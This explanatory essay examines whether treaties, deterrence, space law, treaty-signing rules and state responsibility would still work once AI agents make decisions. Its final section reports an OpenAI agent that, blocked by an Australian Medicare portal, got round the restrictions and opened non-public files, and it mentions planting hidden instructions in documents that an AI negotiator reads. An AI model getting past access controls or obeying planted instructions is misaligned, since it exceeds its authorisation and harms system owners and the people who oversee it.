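# Would today's international norms and institutions survive transformative AI?

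## Norms, institutions and transformative AI

States and companies manage their dealings with one another through treaties, deterrent threats, the laws of war, competition law, contracts and voluntary pledges. These are coordination mechanisms, meaning arrangements that let states or firms act on expectations about each other. People designed nearly all of them when only people made decisions. Lawyers were asking whether they would keep working once machines make many of the decisions before the current generation of AI existed, and the question is still open. It is easy to answer badly because many of these institutions were in poor shape by the end of 2026, for reasons that seem to have little to do with AI.

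### Norms, institutions and law

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave, whether or not it is written down. For example, sailors helped people in distress at sea long before any treaty required it. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that structures behaviour, such as diplomacy, in which ambassadors, embassies and immunities fit together in much the same way in every capital. An organisation is an institution with members, staff and a budget, such as the United Nations. Norms and organisations can weaken independently. The UN could lose half its staff, for example, while the norm against invading a neighbour stayed intact.

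A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set national targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Customary law arises, without any signature, when states follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. It protects a visiting foreign minister from trial in the host country's courts. Some rules are both treaty and custom. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1986 that the ban is also customary law, so it would still bind a state that left the UN. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, relies on that judgment in his case against the United States in *Why US attacks on Iran violate international law?* He is arguing for one side of a war, but the legal point is standard.

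### Why anyone complies

International law has no police force of its own. When states obey it, the usual explanations are self-interest, fear of sanction and belief that the rule is right. Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, drew on all three to discuss the ban on the use of force in *A Moment of Peril—and Possibility—to Reimagine the International Legal Order*, an interview with Gultasli shortly before the United States attacked Iran.

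A rule that froze borders suited the states that championed it in 1945, because the United States had finished expanding across its continent, Britain and France still had empires, and China held a vast territory.

Sanctions mostly take the form of what Hathaway and her co-author Scott Shapiro call outcasting, in which other states shut the rule-breaker out of benefits it used to enjoy. After Russia's attacks on Ukraine, other governments excluded it from the G8 and the Council of Europe and imposed economic sanctions. Outcasting works badly against the strongest states. The United States, Russia and China can each veto enforcement by the UN Security Council, and Hathaway says governments held back from criticising the American operation in Venezuela partly because they feared tariffs.

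Belief in international law can mean two things. Hathaway thinks the founders of the postwar order believed that might does not make right, having just fought a war over it. But she also says that "what makes international law work is that states believe it works", which is a different belief, an expectation about what other states will do. A cynical government that doesn't believe in the rule against conquest, but expects others to defend it, will mostly comply. If enough governments lose that expectation, each of them has less reason to hold back, which gives the next one less reason still. Hathaway calls this a "reverse norm cascade", and it could happen without anybody changing their mind about whether conquest is wrong.

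A state's reasons for complying with a rule can also fail one at a time. A state too strong to punish may keep complying because the rule suits it, then stop when it decides the rule no longer does. This is roughly Hathaway's worry about the United States.

### Transformative AI, AGI and agents

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. AI could be transformative without being AGI. For example, systems that designed weapons and ran factories might transform society even if they were poor at most office work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little or no human direction.

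In late 2026, the best AI agents can finish software and research tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, though people still set the goals and often have to step in on longer jobs. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because some use more demanding definitions than others. Some developers expect it within a few years, while some panels of forecasters put it around the middle of the century. Lawmakers can't wait for them to agree, because an agent that moves money or breaks into a computer raises legal questions whether or not it counts as AGI.

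### Four things that can happen to an institution

An institution under strain may adapt, meaning it changes but still works. For example, the G8 became the G7 when the other members excluded Russia, and those seven governments kept meeting.

An institution may hollow out, meaning that it still exists but no longer shapes behaviour. Balakrishnan Rajagopal, in Verfassungsblog's *International Law in, and as, Crisis* (2026), describes the World Trade Organization this way and calls the damage to its dispute settlement system deliberate sabotage. The WTO's appeal court lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. Since then, governments that lose a case have still been able to appeal, but the court cannot hear them.

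Displacement means something else takes over an institution's function, and collapse means the institution ends with no successor. Nuclear arms control has examples of both. START I, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, ran until 2009, and New START, signed in 2010, replaced it. New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

Real cases do not fit neatly into these categories. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts that the pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so both governments fell back largely on their own intelligence. The treaty had partly hollowed out years before it lapsed. The outcome can also differ between a set of rules and the organisation that administers it. Tzouvala's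 *New Tasks and New Forces* (2026) compares the present with the end of the Bretton Woods monetary system, when President Nixon suspended the exchange of dollars for gold and the United States wrecked a legal system it had itself created. The system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, but the International Monetary Fund, the organisation at its centre, found other work and still exists.

### Maas's scheme: development, displacement, destruction

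In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that increasingly disruptive AI could have three kinds of effect on the global legal order. In *development*, states adjust the law to cover what is new. *Displacement* is a shift from existing international law towards an automated form. *Destruction* is the erosion of that order.

Maas's "development" is close to adaptation as defined above. His "displacement" is narrower because it refers to replacement by machines, whereas one treaty can also displace another. His "destruction" covers both hollowing out and collapse. These are worth separating because a hollowed-out institution still has its texts, staff and habits and might recover, while a collapsed one has to be founded again.

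His account of how technology affects the law is probably more useful than the labels. Technology can affect the law directly, by creating new entities or enabling new behaviour. An AI agent that signs a contract is a new entity, and a lawyer can at least see the gap in the law and try to fill it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests how wide that gap could become, since it treats AI agents as subjects of legal rules, users of legal instruments, and makers and enforcers of law. Technology can also affect the law indirectly, by changing incentives or values. Suppose a government comes to think its lead in AI will let it win disputes it used to take to arbitration. The rules would be as clear as before, with no gap to fill, but the government would have lost its reason to care about them, and better drafting would not fix that.

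Maas thought that international law could in principle accommodate many of the challenges, and that AI might even help to enforce compliance. He considered full displacement unlikely. In practice, though, he expected AI to be destructive in key areas, because the gaps would be hard to patch and AI's strategic advantages would weaken powerful states' reasons to take part. He saw a risk that distinct regimes (bodies of rules on particular subjects) would become obsolete, which is a more modest claim than the end of international law.

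A 2019 estimate of how much legal work machines could take over deserves less weight now. The argument about incentives holds up better, since it depends on what powerful states want and very little on how the software works. Maas returned to displacement in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021), which separates three routes to it: automating rule-making and arbitration, automating monitoring and enforcement, and replacing international law with some other means of controlling behaviour. He also allows that AI could either reduce the fragmentation of international law into separate regimes or speed it up.

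### The condition of international institutions in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face charges. By March the United States was at war with Iran. The US government sent the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, found no legal basis for the attack in that letter. American forces then attacked neutral ships during the blockade of Iran, and Finucane and Ingber (2026) argue in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* that these attacks point to breaches of the Charter against four countries. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine at the time.

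The Article 51 letter is some evidence against Rajagopal's view that Washington has dropped even the pretence of legal constraint. However thin its reasoning, officials who believed that nobody cared about the ban on force would have had little reason to write it. Greenland is better evidence. In January Rajagopal described it as a territory under threat of forcible acquisition. On 22 September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement that recognises Danish sovereignty, according to *Top 7*, the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's review of the year, though the agreement still had to pass through national parliamentary procedures.

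Withdrawals are easier to count. A presidential memorandum of 7 January ordered an end to American participation in and funding of 66 bodies, 31 of them UN entities, as Excélsior reports. In late September the United States also left a European anti-corruption watchdog, a step that ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) places in a wider retreat from global groups. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, has had a worse year than most. Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) counts seven of its 125 member states on their way out, four of which began after Washington launched a campaign against the court in July. (The outlet is a partisan one, and the other three countries announced their exits in 2025, before the campaign.)

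By contrast, the departure of the United States, the world's largest economy, from the Paris Agreement did not set off a wave of withdrawals. It took effect on 27 January, and in November the Brazilian diplomat who had presided over the previous year's climate summit said that no other country had followed. Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* reports that he called this a strengthening of multilateralism. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and staying in a treaty is far from meeting its targets.

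Arms control is in the worst state of all. New START had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new framework, and negotiations had still not begun by December, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from a group that campaigns for such treaties. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Shenzhen statement contains no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*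 (2026). The three presidents also pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, more than three years after the ICC issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why a later failure would be hard to blame on AI

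If transformative AI arrived in 2030 and the ICC had closed by 2032, with no limits on the nuclear powers' arsenals and few governments bothering to justify a war, AI would not necessarily be the cause. Each of these failures would continue a trend that was already visible in 2026, and the trend so far can be explained without AI. Hathaway blames the conduct of the great powers, above all the United States, and the weak response of other states. Rajagopal argues that international law has served dominant states since its colonial origins. On his view there was never a healthy order for AI to damage, so even the starting point for a comparison is disputed.

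Timing would not show whether AI was the cause either. If Hathaway is right about cascades, expectations could hold for years and then give way quickly, so a sudden break in 2031 would look like the work of a new technology even if it wasn't. AI might also be one cause among several. A government that had already stopped fearing sanctions might break a rule only once AI gave it the means, in which case both changes were needed. The influence could also run in the other direction, with weak institutions making it harder for states to agree on limits to AI.

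If AI breaks international rules by removing something the rules need human decision makers to provide, the damage should appear first in the rules that depend on it most, including some that the great powers still support.

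## How a rule can depend on human decision makers

International rules rarely specify that the decision makers are human, but a rule can still depend on their being human to work. The threat of prison, for instance, only deters someone who would mind going there. A human-decision assumption is a fact about human decision makers that a rule needs in order to work. The text seldom states such an assumption, so finding it requires looking at how the rule works.

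### Seven assumptions

The seven assumptions below cover most of the mechanisms that states and companies use. They overlap, and many rules depend on more than one.

- Decision makers are identifiable. Lawsuits, protest notes and arrest warrants all need a name on them. An AI agent can run as many copies at once, on rented computers in several countries, and it may be unclear which copy did what or who started it.
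- They act slowly enough to consult. A duty to notify other states, or a hotline between capitals, is useful only if someone can still change course when the call comes.
- They fear death, loss or punishment. Deterrence needs this, and so do criminal law and the outcasting of states. *Superintelligence and Law* lists three obstacles to punishing AI agents. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, a very capable agent may be impossible to switch off, and the threat may not deter it anyway, because its motives may be unlike those of a person or a company.
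- They form intentions that others can prove. Killing members of an ethnic group is genocide only if the killer meant to destroy the group, at least in part.
- They are few enough to monitor. Inspections were some use under New START because missile bases are large and there are not many of them. Copies of a program are another matter. AI could help the monitors too, since law enforcement has always been patchy partly for lack of staff. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the possibility of agents that catch even the most minor offences, and treats it mainly as a danger, because it would leave no room for civil disobedience.
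- Their orders need other people to carry them out. A president who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who are willing to do it, and some refuse.
- They share enough psychology to read each other's signals. A government that recalls its ambassador expects the other side to understand that it is angry but not about to attack.

### The replacement test

We can test whether a rule needs one of these assumptions by imagining an AI agent in place of the human decision maker, with the rule's text unchanged, and asking whether the rule would still have its effect.

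Some rules do not depend on human decision makers. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state that launches an object liable for the damage that object does to other states and their citizens. If a rocket stage falls on a house in another country, the launching state owes the same compensation whether a person or a program was steering.

Other rules can't be applied as written when no human fills the role they name, but states can still achieve the rules' purpose in another way. The law of the sea, for example, requires states to make the master of a ship help people in distress. A crewless cargo ship has no master, but a government could require its owner to fit life rafts and program the ship to stop.

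Some rules would fail to serve their purpose even if they were reworded to mention AI agents. The threat of a long prison sentence may deter a human spy, but it would not deter an AI agent that steals the same files. It might still deter whoever sent the agent, if the police can find that person and prove the connection. A rule that cannot influence an AI agent directly can therefore still work through the people behind it, as long as such people exist and control what the agent does.

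A rule's failure on the test points to a problem caused by AI only if the rule worked before. For the Outer Space Treaty's duty to consult, that is less certain than it sounds.

### Consultation in orbit

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to hold consultations before going ahead with any activity, planned by it or its nationals, that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful use of space. A state worried about another's plans may request consultations. The duty falls on governments, but it also covers companies' satellites, because Article VI makes each government responsible for its private operators and requires it to supervise them.

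Listner's *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* (2022) traces the duty to consult to Project West Ford, a US Air Force plan to put a belt of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, and the Soviet Union raised the matter at the United Nations. The first launch, in October 1961, left some of the needles in clumps. The United States then suspended the project, promised to consult before similar experiments, and did not launch again until May 1963, which left everyone plenty of time to talk.

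Satellites that steer themselves leave less time for human decisions. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023), by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes how SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites avoid collisions. Several of the people who wrote it work for SpaceX, and others for NASA. About every ten minutes, the software on a satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours, compares it with a list of nearby objects, and changes the plan if the risk of a collision is too high. Once the software has chosen a manoeuvre, a satellite in its working orbit typically carries it out within about five hours.

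Ormsbee (2025) writes in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* that split-second decisions leave no time for the kind of consultation the drafters had in mind. But five hours is long enough for a phone call, and the number of decisions looks like the bigger obstacle. In its latest half-yearly report to the American communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by its older satellites and 142,015 by its newer ones between December 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. The twelve-month total was more than 355,000, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026). SpaceX coordinated with other operators only "hundreds of times" in the latest six months.

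Most of these manoeuvres probably would not require consultation. SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a small burn to avoid a collision rarely interferes with anyone. But the treaty calls for consultation over "potentially harmful interference", and Listner thinks the word "potentially" is so broad that almost any space activity could qualify. If only one manoeuvre in a hundred did, diplomats would have to hold 11 consultations a day about a single company.

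### Starlink and OneWeb, 2021

In spring 2021 people had to coordinate with one of these automated satellites. A newly launched satellite from OneWeb, a competitor of SpaceX, was climbing to its working orbit and due to pass close to a Starlink satellite. SpaceNews reported OneWeb as saying that the US Space Force, which tracks objects in orbit, had predicted the two would pass about 60 metres apart on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of a collision.

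SpaceX's director of satellite policy gave the company's version in a letter to the regulator (Goldman, 2021). The companies exchanged emails and then spoke twice by phone on 2 April. On the first call, SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, and the two sides agreed to wait for better data. On the second, OneWeb decided it couldn't wait, because it needs more time to plan a satellite's move. It asked SpaceX to switch off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance system, and SpaceX did. OneWeb moved its satellite the next day, and the two satellites passed more than a kilometre apart.

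OneWeb's head of government affairs first told The Verge much the same about the switch-off. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, so it had switched the system off. SpaceX told the regulator that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements to the press. OneWeb denied making the offer and stood by its story. The companies also disagreed about how dangerous the encounter had been. SpaceX said the 1.3% came from comparing the two companies' orbital data, and that OneWeb had admitted its own data understated the uncertainty. Neither company was neutral, because SpaceX was asking the regulator for permission to move 2,825 planned satellites to lower orbits and OneWeb was trying to block the move.

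The episode looks like a clumsy consultation that worked, though Ormsbee presents it as a dangerous near miss that exposed a gap in the law. SpaceX and OneWeb agree that they were in touch beforehand and that the avoidance system was off while the OneWeb satellite moved. People at SpaceX could take the software out of the decision, and once they had, the two companies dealt with each other in the ordinary way.

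### Consultation between machines

Switching off one satellite's software doesn't solve the problem when both fleets are large and automated. Each satellite might plan a dodge without knowing the other's plan, and the two could steer into each other. When Hejduk and colleagues wrote, the Space Force checked operators' planned paths against one another only every eight hours, and machines had no standard format for exchanging decisions. NASA and SpaceX had dealt with the problem for their own satellites by agreeing on a rule in advance, so they didn't have to consult at every encounter. SpaceX's satellites would do all the dodging, and NASA would announce its moves at least 24 hours ahead and then stick to them. Hejduk and colleagues doubted that this would work for many large automated fleets, since one party can't do the dodging for everyone.

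Ormsbee proposes that the United States embrace "instantaneous consultations between non-human actors". He would use American launch and radio licences to enforce the responsible use of automated systems, and eventually seek a wider agreement through the UN. The month he published this, NASA (2025) described something close to a working version. Operators send their satellites' planned paths to a screening service run by SpaceX, quickly receive warnings of close approaches, and can accept responsibility for moving. In a test, NASA's Starling mission, a group of four small satellites, accepted responsibility for moving. The software then planned and carried out a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite.

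The wording of Article IX therefore seems to fit badly, but states could still serve its purpose. A government might authorise satellites to exchange data as its way of consulting, or agree on right-of-way rules beforehand, and neither would require a new theory of what a satellite is.

The rule was not working even before automation. Listner found that in more than fifty years, which included several anti-satellite weapons tests, no state had ever formally invoked either the duty to consult or the right to ask for consultation. He puts this down mostly to secrecy, since a government that consults gives away something about its military plans, and one that asks for consultation may reveal what its spies have found out. When China complained to the UN in December 2021 that Starlink satellites had twice come close to its space station, it relied on Article V, which concerns dangers to astronauts.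 The United States replied that the risk had not met its threshold for an emergency warning and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact, according to the text of the note in The Space Review.

Secrecy is also holding back consultation between machines. In October 2026 SpaceX said that its satellites had encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites of other operators that year, and that only about half of them shared their planned paths, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*. Some operators were protecting commercial information, and others could not get their governments' permission. In August one Starlink received a warning 30 minutes before another satellite was due to pass, too late to fire its engine. It turned edge-on to present a smaller target, and the other satellite went by at 134 metres. (This is SpaceX's account,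 and SpaceX has an interest in operators joining a platform that it runs.)

There is also some confusion about whose job it is to coordinate. After a satellite launched on a Chinese rocket passed 200 metres from a Starlink satellite in December 2025, a SpaceX vice president complained that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of existing satellites. The launch company, CAS Space, answered that its mission had ended nearly 48 hours before the encounter, as Thubron reports in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite*.

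Satellites are an easy case in one respect, because their software follows thresholds that engineers set and nobody suspects it of bluffing or wanting anything. It challenges the assumptions about speed and number, but not those about fear, intention and shared psychology.

### Does all of international security assume human control?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a far broader claim in a June 2026 essay in Persuasion. He writes that the "entire international security architecture" rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons and ultimately decide whether to kill. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, would upend this because it would be an agent with its own objectives rather than a tool.

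Rules about what states may own and where they may put it mostly pass the replacement test, so Miotti's "entire" is too strong. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and a warhead there is a violation no matter who or what would fire it. New START's cap on deployed warheads was also a limit on objects. Miotti is more convincing about nuclear deterrence, which needs somebody who fears retaliation, and about the restraint that comes from soldiers who might refuse an order.

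He could fairly reply that he worries about people losing control of AI, not about AI replacing human decision makers. An AI agent that takes over a general's decisions may still work for the general's government, whereas the superintelligence in his essay works for nobody. A government might then want to respect a limit on warheads but be unable to because it no longer controlled them. Nearly every international rule would fail in that situation, since nearly all of them operate through governments. But whether people will lose control of AI is a separate dispute, and the way states designed their security arrangements does little to settle it.

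Institutions have adapted to automatic decisions before, which offers a precedent for cases where AI stays under control. When two airliners converge, their collision avoidance systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, a Russian crew followed a human controller's order to descend despite the system's instruction to climb. They hit a cargo jet whose crew had followed the system's instruction to descend, and 71 people died. The International Civil Aviation Organization then clarified its rules so that pilots follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

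In stock markets, by contrast, regulators slowed the machines down so that people could catch up, much as switching off the Starlink satellite's avoidance system did in 2021. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, amid heavy automated trading. Regulators then introduced a five-minute halt for large companies' shares that moved by 10% within five minutes.

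These precedents give some hope about the problem of speed, but they don't carry over easily to weapons. No pilot wants a collision, and national regulators can ground an airline or suspend a trading firm that ignores the rules. Rival armies share an interest in avoiding accidental war, but no regulator has that kind of power over them. A pause or a common signalling standard would also do nothing about an agent that does not fear punishment.

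Miotti proposes an international ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would enforce with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. This pressure would work only on companies and states whose leaders fear losing something. Monitors would look for data centres big enough to see from space, so the ban would also need projects to be few enough to watch. Miotti warns that they may not stay few for long, because within a few years superintelligence might take so little computing power to build that monitoring would become impossible.

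## Who can bind a state and who answers for an AI agent's acts

A ban like Miotti's would need a treaty, and a treaty binds a state only if someone with the authority agrees to it on the state's behalf. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 with ministers and ambassadors in mind, sets out who has that authority. Separate rules determine when a state is responsible for something that went wrong. AI agents cause fairly little trouble for the rules on signing, but a good deal more for the rules on responsibility.

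### Signing for a state

Under Article 7 of the convention, a person represents a state if they produce "full powers", a document in which their government names them as its representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need one. An ambassador can settle the text of a treaty with the host country without the document, but can't commit their own state to it. The document is also unnecessary if the governments' practice shows that they intended to do without it.

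The convention defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons", so under the current text a government couldn't issue them to an AI agent. Two other articles make this limit less important. Article 8 lets a state confirm a treaty that someone concluded without authority, so a foreign minister could presumably adopt terms that two AI agents had settled. Article 11 lets states express consent by any means they agree on, and two governments might agree to treat a message from a particular system as consent.

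Governments already accept some treaty changes by doing nothing. Technical amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea take effect unless enough governments object before a deadline. This procedure works because officials have time to read the amendments. If AI agents proposed new ones every night, most deadlines would pass before anyone had read them.

A human might also sign terms that only an AI agent has understood, and treaty law makes little allowance for this. In 1994 the International Court of Justice considered minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed in 1990. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make a binding agreement. The court found from the text and the circumstances that the minutes were binding, and saw no need to consider what he had intended. A minister who signs 4,000 pages of machine-written tariff schedules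 would bind the state in the same way. Because tribunals start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, the state could also be bound to consequences that only the AI agent had spotted.

Ministers often sign agreements they haven't read. They rely on officials who have, and those officials can explain the terms to a parliament before it approves them. The law never required anyone to understand a treaty, probably because it was hard to imagine one that nobody had understood.

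### Error, fraud, corruption and coercion

A state can sometimes escape a treaty if its consent was seriously flawed. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers error, but only about a fact or situation that was an essential basis of the state's consent. Misjudging the treaty's consequences isn't enough. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the mistake or had reason to suspect one. In 1962 Thailand argued before the International Court of Justice that an old map had wrongly put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side of the border. The court rejected the plea, partly because officials who knew the area had seen the map decades earlier and raised no objection. The plea would probably also fail for a government that let an AI agent check the facts, since it knows that these systems make mistakes.

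Under Article 49, fraud has to be the conduct of another negotiating state. Suppose one state's AI agent invents a figure for its country's fish stocks, nobody in that government knows, and the other state signs because of the figure. It is unclear whether the first state has committed fraud, because no human lied. The other state would do better to plead error, which doesn't require anyone to have lied.

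Article 50 covers a negotiating state that corrupts another's representative. An AI agent has no use for money, but an opponent could tamper with it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it will read. Much like a bribe, this would make the negotiator work for the other side. A lawyer could read "corruption" broadly enough to include such tampering, or argue that it was fraud, and a sympathetic tribunal would probably accept one of these arguments.

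Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally. The standard example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, whom German leaders bullied overnight in Berlin in March 1939 until he signed his country over to Germany. An AI agent has no family or career to threaten, so replacing the human representative with one removes both the danger and the need for the rule. Persuasion is more worrying, because none of these articles helps if a very persuasive AI system talks a human negotiator into a bad deal without lying.

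### Contracts that no person reviewed

Commercial law has dealt with automated decisions for longer, because companies that wanted to trade this way needed to know their contracts would stand. Article 12 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic contracting provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because no natural person reviewed what an automated system did, even if both sides used automated systems. Article 14 protects a person who makes a typing mistake while dealing with such a system and gets no chance to correct it.

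Article 12 doesn't settle who is bound, but the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, has a default rule. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Attribution means legally treating an act as the act of a particular state or company. The other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

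Courts have reached similar results without new legislation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how Air Canada had to pay after its customer service software promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

It is harder when a contract's validity depends on what somebody knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided such a case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that one of B2C2's directors had written. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its software, and the normal orders disappeared from one of its markets. B2C2's program then sold about 309 ether for roughly ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

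Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. Both sides here were using programs, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority concluded that the relevant knowledge was its programmer's. He had put in the ten-bitcoin price as a fallback for times when market data ran out. The court found that he had not known, when he wrote the program or at any time before the trades, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and that he was not trying to take advantage of such a mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

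This method depends on a person having chosen the program's response in advance. An AI agent chooses its own means, and its developer trained it without writing rules for particular situations, so the developer will usually have known nothing about a specific trade. It may also be unclear whose knowledge should count. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a business that takes a model somebody else built, adds software that lets it act repeatedly on its own, and connects it to a live database. They argue that the EU AI Act's distinction between the "provider" of a system and its "deployer" breaks down in this case.

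Judge Jonathan Mance dissented in *Quoine*. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought the answer was, at once, that something had gone badly wrong. His test suits AI agents better because it doesn't depend on what any real person knew when the program ran.

### When an act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under the articles, a state is responsible when an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law.

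Article 4 attributes the acts of state organs, such as armies, courts and tax offices, to the state. Article 5 adds people and companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison. Under Article 7, the state answers for all of these even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they are acting in their official capacity. So if a tax office's AI agent broke into a foreign bank, the government couldn't easily excuse itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do it. The tax office's decision to run the agent would be an act of the state even if Article 7, which is about people and bodies, didn't cover software.

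Private actors fall under a different rule, Article 8, which attributes their conduct to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has set a high bar for control. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it lacked effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The Commission's commentary adds that a state does not generally take on the risk that private actors will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully.

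AI agents could make this gap much more useful to governments. A ministry might hire a company to collect economic data abroad, the company might give the job to an AI agent, and the agent might break into a foreign central bank without being told to. If the ministry had run the same agent itself, the state would probably have to answer for the break-in.

Intent matters less here than in criminal law. Under the Commission's approach, whether a breach requires intent depends on the rule in question. Many rules don't require it, though some that protect people in war do.

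A state can also be responsible for failing to stop what others do. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The underlying duty, called due diligence, requires reasonable efforts, and a state that makes them has complied even if the harm still happens.

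Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms, and the United States has been reluctant to call it law. Australia said in 2017 that if a state knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and can stop it, the state should take reasonable steps to do so.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

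In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching Australian medical spending. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the restrictions and opened non-public files. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

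The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. Together with the same magazine's first report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, they give this sequence:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files (it is still 18 June in the United States, the date that officials first gave) |
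| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |

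OpenAI therefore first told the government 83 days after the incident, and at least 29 days after recording it. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. The government's own systems never detected the intrusion, so without OpenAI's report the government might still not know about it.

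The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. It said the information the agent retrieved included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and its email also mentioned parts of internal program files and settings. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things retrieved, but the email reported no evidence of that. Marles described the agent's use of three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". But the tabled documents show that, before turning to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which is hard to reconcile with his description.

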